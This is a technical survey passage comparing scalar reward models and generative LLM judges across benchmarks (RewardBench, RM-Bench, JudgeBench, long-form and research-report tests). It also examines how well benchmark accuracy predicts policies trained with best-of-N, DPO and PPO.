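Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a thinking judge on the same preference data in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (March 2026). Both used Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a 2024 model. The scalar model used a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin. They trained the judge first on a small set of worked examples and then with GRPO.

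| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 89.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Thinking judge | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Untrained judge | 68.3 | 37.1 | 45.8 |

The scalar model wins all three tests here, whereas the generative judges led on RM-Bench and JudgeBench in the GRAM-R² experiments. The results may differ partly because Zhou and colleagues gave the judge credit for a pair only if it picked the right response in both orders. The judge's 53.4 on JudgeBench therefore means that between 53% and 77% of its individual verdicts were correct, a range that includes the scalar model's 60.9.

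### RightDiff: training a judge on the differences that matter

A judge trained only on whether its verdict is right can learn shortcuts, such as preferring the longer response. Chen, Huang and colleagues (*RIGHTDIFF*, 2026) tried to prevent this by also rewarding a judge for naming the differences that decide the comparison. Their judge, RightDiff, first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on each, and gives a verdict.

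For the training examples, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote each step separately. When writing the criteria, it saw only the prompt and the list of differences, so it couldn't tailor the criteria to a response it had already judged better. Chen, Huang and colleagues discarded every example whose verdict disagreed with the original preference label. The remaining examples also provided reference lists of the important differences.

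The judge then trained with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. With $K$ reference points, the reward is

$$R = R_{out} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

where $R_{out}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $s_{ij}$ measures how well the judge's point $i$ matches reference point $j$. Another language model does the matching. Each point can match only one other, and only the first $K$ of the judge's points count. Suppose there are three reference points and the judge lists five, of which the first three match with strengths 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The reward is 0.5 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two extra points earn nothing, so the judge gains nothing by padding its list.

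The table compares RightDiff with models from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Design | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Chat | RM-Bench Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, Qwen3 8B | Thinking judge | 86.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| RightDiff, Qwen3 4B | Thinking judge | 84.8 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen3 8B | Thinking judge | 82.2 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
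| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 57.5 |

RightDiff is strongest on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the errors are factual and style can mislead most easily. JudgeLRM is well ahead in mathematics. Training on the verdict alone raised RightDiff's RewardBench score from 84.2 to 85.4 but lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.5 to 71.8. Training on the full reward raised both scores, so the extra supervision made more difference on RM-Bench, the subtler test. The extra supervision also made the judge's reasons match the reference lists more closely.

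Chen, Huang and colleagues report that RightDiff's average over RewardBench and RM-Bench, 81.1, beats all open-source reward models. This is true of the models they tested, which did not include Skywork-Reward-V2. The first-generation Skywork-Reward 8B scored about 93 on RewardBench and 70.1 on RM-Bench, an average between 81 and 82, though the two scores may come from slightly different releases. The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. RightDiff's results are therefore better evidence for its training method than for its claim to rank first.

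The gains for a trained policy were similarly modest. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with DPO on preferences from different reward models. With RightDiff 8B, the policy's win rate on Arena Hard rose from 51.3% to 56.4%, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 42.5%. With a scalar Skywork model, the win rates were 55.1% and 41.5%. The two reward models' results differ by only about one point, less than the usual uncertainty of an Arena Hard score.

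### Judges tested on altered inputs

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, while Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative judges and 7 scalar models on 12 kinds of alteration. They sampled 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 for each test.

Seven alterations change the responses' style. Each makes the worse response longer, more confident, more flattering, more emotional, better formatted, more specific or richer in citations, and removes that feature from the better response. Two others add a statement about the writer's gender or race to the better response. The last three leave the responses alone and instead add a claim that most people prefer the worse response, insert a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first, or swap the order of the responses.

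Rewriting can accidentally change which response is better, so Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs and Zhou and colleagues dropped those on which it disagreed with the human label. This left 4,504 test items. They measured each judge's sensitivity as the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before the alteration and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts correct before the alteration}}$$

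The scalar models have results for only nine of the tests, because the last three alterations don't apply to a model that reads one response at a time. The last column below therefore averages every judge's published results over those nine tests, weighting each test by its size, as Zhou and colleagues do.

| Judge | Design | Accuracy before alteration | Sensitivity, all tests taken | Sensitivity, nine shared tests |
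|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose, reasoning | 83.9 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | General-purpose | 80.4 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose, reasoning | 83.4 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | General-purpose, reasoning | 83.8 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | General-purpose | 75.8 | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Generative, trained to judge | 75.2 | 23.9 | 27.6 |
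| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | Generative, trained to judge | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 83.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 79.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Ai2's reward model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Scalar | 83.1 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges are less sensitive than specialised ones, and that reasoning helps. The large general-purpose judges do have low sensitivity, but on the nine shared tests, two of the three reasoning models are more sensitive than Skywork-Reward-V2 and than Kimi K2, which the table lists without reasoning. This suggests that a model's size and general ability matter at least as much as reasoning on these tests.

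Among scalar models, the training data appear to matter most. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on a larger, better-curated dataset than the first Skywork model and is about half as sensitive to the alterations. Ai2's model is as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2 on the unaltered pairs but twice as sensitive to the alterations, so high accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee robustness.

Part of the measured sensitivity is noise, because any rewording can change some verdicts. The alterations made 288 of Skywork-Reward-V2 8B's correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts correct, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. For Ai2's model, the numbers were 588 and 161, so the alterations clearly made it less accurate.

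The identity tests are harder to interpret. Scalar models changed between 15% and 55% of their correct verdicts after a statement about gender or race was added to the better response, and the generative judges changed between 9% and 40%. Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence of social bias, but judges might also mark an answer down because opening with an irrelevant personal statement is slightly odd. Testing an equally irrelevant statement that doesn't mention identity would help separate the two explanations.

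Zhou and colleagues made both designs much less sensitive to misleading features by training them on extra wrong responses with those features added. Sensitivity fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for the scalar model built on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 20.7% to 10.8% for the judge. Most of the scalar model's change came from the new data. Adding the data and keeping the hinge loss gave 14.4%, while changing only the loss gave 30.4%.

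The trained scalar model was more accurate on altered pairs (80.5%) than on the originals (75.5%). A model that ignored the misleading features would score the same on both, so this one may have learned that responses with those features tend to be worse. If so, it would underrate good answers that happen to be long or confident. Its JudgeBench score fell from 60.9 to 58.3, while its RM-Bench score rose from 69.8 to 71.3.

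Researchers found in 2025 that graders that check a response against a reference answer could still give false credit to trivial responses, and that reasoning prompts did not reliably help.

### Swapping the order of the responses

To measure position bias, Zhou and colleagues showed each judge a pair of responses with the better one first, then swapped their order. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that the swap reversed.

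| Judge | Correct with the better response first | Correct verdicts reversed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 67.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.0% | 52.8% |

Reasoning models are the most stable here, although Kimi K2 matched them on the nine shared tests. The two judges with the highest accuracy in the first column are also the least stable. Qwen3 8B scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the right answer always comes first, but it picks the right answer in both orders on only 47% of pairs, compared with 72% for Claude. A test that uses only one order can therefore reward position bias.

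Asking the judge twice, once in each order, doubles the computation. This adds little for an answer-only judge, but a thinking judge has to write its reasoning twice. If the judge outputs probabilities, developers can average them to get a preference, but if it outputs only verdicts, two contradictory verdicts produce a tie. This would happen to at least 40% of pairs with Qwen3 8B and at least 6% with DeepSeek-R1, and each tie would use two judgements without giving the policy any information about which response is better.

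Checking every order soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, because four responses can already appear in 24 orders. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) shuffled the reports shown to several generative judges, and accuracy changed by as much as seven points. Reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Long answers and research reports

Long responses make these problems harder, because the judge has more text to check and a mistake takes up a smaller share of it. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics. Its better responses average about 3,200 tokens and the worse ones about 2,700. In every category except mathematics, the reward model must pick the best of four responses.

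Skywork-Reward-V2 3B, a scalar model from 2025, narrowly ranked first overall with 74.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6 and Ai2's 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 74.4. It ranked first because of the question-answering category, where it scored 87.5 and nearly every other model scored between 46 and 61. On answers based on retrieved documents, it scored 57.3, the lowest of the 22 models listed. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2, while the scalar models ranged from 65 to 79.

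The position of an error also affects how well reward models detect it. The researchers inserted factual errors or harmful statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and tested GPT-4o and the scalar Skywork-Reward 8B. GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer, and it was worse at finding errors in the middle. Skywork-Reward was less affected by length and was best at finding errors near the end. Both are 2024 models, and with only one of each kind tested, we can't tell whether these patterns are typical of their designs.

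When researchers trained scalar and generative models on pairs from four length ranges, the scalar models did about equally well whatever the length of their training examples, while the generative models did better after training on longer texts. Judges trained to compare pairs often failed when choosing among four responses. Skywork-Critic 8B gave an invalid answer in 69% of cases, and RISE-Judge 32B did so in 23%.

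Generative judges have a much clearer lead on research reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues collected reports by AI research agents and by language models with web search. Their benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four, and the reports in each group differ in length by at most 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against detailed rubrics to determine the best one in each group. Doctoral students and people with doctorates then removed the groups where they completely disagreed with the scores.

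| Model | Design | Average | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | Generative | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Generative | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 71.3 | 91.9 |
| Ai2's reward model, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 61.6 | 68.1 |

The seven highest averages are all from general-purpose generative models released in 2024 and 2025. Most are far larger than the scalar models, but size alone can't explain why the results differ from those on the long-form benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats Ai2's 70-billion-parameter scalar model by 15 points here but trails it by 0.8 points on the long-form benchmark. The length matching may contribute, since the better responses on the long-form benchmark tend to be longer. The labels may also favour judges similar to the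 models that scored the reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is from the same family as one of those models.

Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 is the closest thing here to a test of reasoning, and their averages are the same. The gains on JudgeBench were large, but there judges could check answers to difficult problems by working them out.

Whether the judge compares reports or grades them separately makes a much bigger difference. In Liu, Zhong and colleagues' experiments, direct comparison was more accurate by an average of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on groups of three and 28.4 on groups of four. The judges gave many reports the same grade, most often 80 or 85 out of 100. In the long-form results, GPT-4.1 scored 74.6 when it chose among the responses and 53.1 when it graded each one, partly because a tie counts as an error. Scalar models rarely produce ties because their scores are much finer.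 The gap matters for training with PPO and GRPO because they use grades of single responses, and that is the task these judges do worst.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined 52 cases in which at least two of three widely used judges chose the wrong report. In about 33 of them, the judges focused on qualities that were not in the rubric used to determine the right answer. The judges had not seen that rubric, so many of these errors may reflect different priorities rather than an inability to tell a good report from a bad one.

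## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy matters to developers only if a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Several research teams have tested this by optimising one policy against many reward models and checking whether the more accurate ones produced better results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine public ones for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and had people vote on the resulting policies. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models and PPO with 17.

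Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well but those of reinforcement learning poorly. In reinforcement learning, it separates bad reward models from adequate ones but is little help in choosing among the adequate ones.

The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A value of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

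| Study | Reward models | Policy | Optimisation | Measure of quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different label noise | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Best-of-1,280 | Another of the ten models | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PPO | Another of the ten models | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 public models | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
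| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven public test sets | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine public test sets | 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst model |

The two figures in the last row are calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues published for each model.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten scalar reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same roughly 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each model. Each model served in turn as the gold evaluator, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. Accuracy is how often the proxy ranks the two responses to a RewardBench prompt in the same order as the gold model.

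They optimised the policy against every reward model, once with best-of-1,280 sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of success compares the policy trained on the proxy with the policy trained on the gold model itself. If $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ the starting policy, the measure is

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{proxy}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{gold}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

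If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy trained on the gold model 3.0 and the policy trained on the proxy 2.5, the normalised drop ratio is 0.75, because training on the proxy produced three-quarters of the gain from training on the gold model. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse. The name is misleading, because a higher ratio is better.

Wen and colleagues describe the relationship between accuracy and this ratio as weakly positive. The correlation of 0.64 under PPO is not negligible, but it leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and reward models of similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The most accurate proxy also did not reliably produce the best policy. It averaged 0.63 with best-of-N sampling and 0.52 with PPO, on a scale where 1 means that its policy always ranked first and 0.5 that it always ranked second.

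The correlation also depended on which pairs of responses they used to measure accuracy. The most predictive pairs had a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N sampling, but a top-ranked response and a middling one for PPO. PPO pushes the policy towards responses that the gold model ranks highly, so it matters more whether the proxy can tell good responses from very good ones. A benchmark that pairs a good answer with an obviously bad one does not test this.

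Accuracy in one subject was a poor guide to improvement in that subject under PPO. On mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain was 0.61 with best-of-N sampling but 0.15 with PPO. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO because a single set of parameters serves all of them. Rewriting the test prompts so that they no longer matched the prompts used for optimisation also steadily weakened the correlation under PPO.

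Testing reward models on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 with best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 with PPO. Using different random samples of responses changed the two-response figures by about 0.04. At equal annotation cost, the extra responses brought no clear benefit under PPO.

Wen and colleagues reran the PPO experiment with the same reward models to test the effect of a KL penalty. The rank correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05, and 0.63 with 0.10. The main experiment, also with no penalty, had given 0.61, so differences of 0.1 between such correlations may be noise.

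All ten reward models learned the same kind of mistake from randomly reversed labels, but real reward models also differ in their data and backbones. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of the data, then models with Qwen2.5 backbones of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this time using only best-of-N sampling. Accuracy predicted the result much less well when the amount of data varied than when the backbone did.

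### Nine public reward models and 12,190 votes

A reward model used as the gold evaluator can miss the same flaws as the proxies, especially when they all share a backbone. Frick and colleagues avoided this by using people as the evaluators. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the preferences of each.

The original policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 16. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected one came from a randomly selected rank, which was the same for every reward model. Ordinary DPO on these pairs produced nine policies. In September 2024, Frick and colleagues placed them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

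They compared the votes with their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts from public test sets with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. The table shows accuracy on this second part and the Arena score of each policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, average of five test sets | Arena score of the policy |
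|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM 8B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B Reward | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B Reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1172 |

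The untrained policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest reward model came last. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, so voters would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

Accuracy on the earlier Arena votes predicted the new votes better than any other metric that Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Metrics that compare the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the human ranking had almost no correlation with the new votes. Such rankings average over thousands of comparisons, which probably hides the errors on individual pairs that affect training. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the new votes better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any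 weak category during training.

Among the test sets with checkable answers, mathematics was the best single predictor. The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.75 for mathematics and 0.60 for the average of all five sets. Excluding a single model, Athene-RM 70B, lowers these to about 0.61 and 0.33.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so the best one is likely to look better than it really is. The experiment was too expensive to repeat with more models, so we don't know how much the ranking of metrics would change.

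The setting also helped accuracy on Arena votes predict the final evaluation. The benchmark and that evaluation used voters from the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of votes as the benchmark. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation would be lower if the test prompts differed more from the training prompts.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. But Frick and colleagues selected reward models near the top of RewardBench, so the differences in their scores were small and may have reflected tuning to the benchmark. The result is a good reason not to choose between two leading models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't mean that a model scoring 60 would train a better policy than one scoring 90.

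### Designing a benchmark around overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also start from the weak correlation between existing benchmarks and the quality of optimised policies. They use overoptimization, which occurs when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model, to compare ways of building a test set.

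They advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal. One reason for caution is that a reward model can avoid overoptimization because its scores hardly distinguish between responses, which gives the policy little to exploit but also little to learn from.

An earlier paper by the same lead authors, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, applied similar ideas to mathematics. It introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares a correct solution with several wrong ones instead of one. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. The paper recommends making correct and incorrect solutions as similar as possible apart from correctness, because otherwise a reward model can score well by recognising a surface feature, such as the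 boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 sampling

RewardBench 2 uses much the same format as RewardMATH. To test whether its scores are useful, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven public test sets, which cover mathematics, code, general reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example answers. The researchers then calculated how well best-of-16 sampling worked with each of 113 reward models.

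The average of these results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 average. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the strongest correlation with the overall result, perhaps because false statements make any kind of answer worse. Math was a strong predictor of results in both math and code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, but none of the seven test sets directly measures the skills those two domains cover.

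The correlation of 0.87 is partly due to the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger language models as the policy, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These models got more of their 16 answers right, so even a poor reward model would often pick a correct one. This made differences between reward models less clear, so they kept the weaker policy. The wide range of reward models, from very poor to leading, probably raised the correlation too. For a developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong policy, the benchmark will probably be less helpful than 0.87 suggests.

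### PPO with 17 reward models

PPO needs a full training run for each reward model, so Malik and colleagues used only 17, all scalar models that they trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT with a KL penalty of 0.05. They scored each policy on nine public test sets and reported its best checkpoint across several training settings. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a policy trained with DPO on the preference data they used for many of the reward models scored 60.3.

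Nine of the 17 reward models had a backbone from the same family as the policy, reasonable benchmark scores, and training data that matched the prompts used in PPO. In the table, "SFT" is the starting policy and "RL" is that policy after preference training and reinforcement learning. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different test sets, so numbers are not comparable between the two columns.

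| | Backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
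| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The benchmark scores run from 49.8 to 68.5, but every policy finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 scores $x$ and the PPO scores $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-4.8}{\sqrt{282.4 \times 1.22}} \approx -0.26$$

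with averages of 60.6 for $x$ and 60.1 for $y$. Leaving out the lowest-scoring reward model, number 9, gives −0.22.

Neither figure shows that accuracy is harmful. With nine points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with either a negative or a moderately positive relationship.

The differences between the policies are also about the size of the noise. Malik and colleagues list the same backbone, data, learning rate and number of training passes for reward models 4 and 7, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point gap is two-thirds of the whole range in the table. If ten more benchmark points really added 0.3 points to the policy's score, the expected difference between the top and bottom rows would be about 0.6 points, which noise of this size would easily hide.

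All nine reward models learned from the Tulu preference data, and most differ only in how fast or how long they trained. The comparison therefore can't show whether a better dataset or a larger backbone would have produced a better policy. The policies may also have reached a limit set by the preference data or the KL penalty, since most scored within half a point of the policy trained with DPO.

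A narrow range of reward models can't be the whole explanation, however. Across the same nine models, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.71 with the best-of-16 score, although this falls to 0.35 without model 9. So the benchmark scores probably reflect some real differences between these models that did not carry over to PPO.

Accuracy does predict the result of PPO over a wider range of scores. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on deliberately reversed labels. These models scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. With these three added to the other nine, the correlation between benchmark and policy scores is 0.88. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to detect a reward model that will fail to improve the policy or even damage it, but few developers would consider using a model as bad as those three.

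### When reward model and policy come from different lineages

The most accurate of the 17 reward models produced some of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues built three reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base model Ai2 used for Tulu 3 8B. Two more were built on Tulu 3 8B but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

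| Backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The highest-scoring reward model raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, from 54.1 to 54.5, while the nine models above raised it by 5.4 to 6.6. The third model in the table did no better than one of the models trained on reversed labels. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

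The same three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, where they scored responses from the same Tulu policy, so they could judge its ordinary responses well. Problems appeared only when training on their scores changed the policy.

One possible cause is that reward models give higher scores to text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked the output of its own backbone or close relatives somewhat higher than the other families did. Training with a Llama-based reward model could then make a Tulu policy write more like Llama and answer correctly less often. They did not test this explanation. The effect was slight, and it would not explain the weak results of the two Tulu models trained on Skywork data.

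The evidence for this effect comes from a few reward models and one policy. PPO is hard to set up when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, so every reward model in the experiment uses Tulu's tokenizer. None was built on Qwen or Gemma, for example, so we can't tell whether a more distant lineage would be worse. But the loss was several points even with two fine-tuned versions of one base model, which are about as close as two different lineages can be.

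Across all 17 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO score is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation is 0.91 with that model and 0.87 without it. The 17 models' RewardBench 2 scores also closely follow their RewardBench scores, and have correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 with their scores on RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, so choosing by any of these benchmarks would have led to roughly the same models.

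Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own policy's lineage, instead of using the leading model itself. The recipe would include the preference data, loss and training settings. Their results support the advice about lineage better than the advice about recipes, since the nine recipes in the first table all worked about equally well.

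### Where the studies agree and clash

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies about how well benchmarks can guide training comes from how each study optimised its policy. Frick and colleagues had their reward models choose among 16 responses from the unchanged policy, then trained on the choices with DPO. They found a high correlation, as did Malik and colleagues with best-of-16 sampling, which gives the reward model nearly the same task. Under PPO, the reward model has to judge responses from a policy that keeps changing, and both teams that used PPO found a weaker correlation.

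This may also explain why lineage didn't seem to matter on Chatbot Arena. The scalar Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B was among the reward models most closely related to the policy that Frick and colleagues trained. But the policy trained with it scored 28 points below the one trained with InternLM2 7B, which comes from an unrelated family. The reward models differed in both data and lineage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

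Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve the correlation. This does not contradict the lineage effect, since no mismatch could arise when all their reward models shared a backbone with the policy. Their correlation of 0.64 under PPO is therefore probably higher than a developer would find when choosing among public reward models with different backbones.

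The results for mathematics also conflict. Accuracy in mathematics predicted human votes better than accuracy in any other single subject, but it predicted almost nothing about gains in mathematics under PPO in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The reason may again be that the first result came from choosing among fixed responses and the second from training with PPO. The outcomes also differ, because Arena voters judged every kind of answer, and accuracy in mathematics may be a sign of a generally capable reward model.

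None of these experiments varies the reward model's design in a controlled way. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues used the same scalar architecture throughout, and most of their models differ in labels, data or training settings. Frick and colleagues used nine public models that all score one response at a time. Some rate several separate qualities, but each model also has its own data, size and backbone, so the votes can't show which training target is better. Frick and colleagues also benchmarked language models as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within a point of the best scalar model on the prompts with checkable answers, but they trained no policy on a judge's verdicts.

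The flat PPO results therefore apply to scalar models with a Bradley-Terry loss. Malik and colleagues leave experiments with generative models to future work. Accuracy may predict training results even less reliably for generative models, because many benchmarks test how well a judge compares responses, and judges do worse at the grading that PPO and GRPO require. Validation accuracy can mislead even when the task stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the lead of thinking judges over answer-only judges often shrinks or reverses when they are used to train a policy.

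## Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure which pairs a reward model gets wrong, how far apart it scores the two responses in a pair, or what the policy writes once its behaviour starts to change, and all three affect training. Theorists have used each of these to explain why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy, and experiments have partly tested each explanation.

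### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a policy can write only three responses to a prompt, with true quality 0, 0.9 and 1, and starts by writing each equally often. Its expected quality is 0.633. One round of training multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{new}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')}}$$

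*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this shift exponential tilting. It is the exact solution when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1. The table shows the policy's expected quality under four sets of scores. In the last column, GRPO's normalisation rescales the scores before the round.

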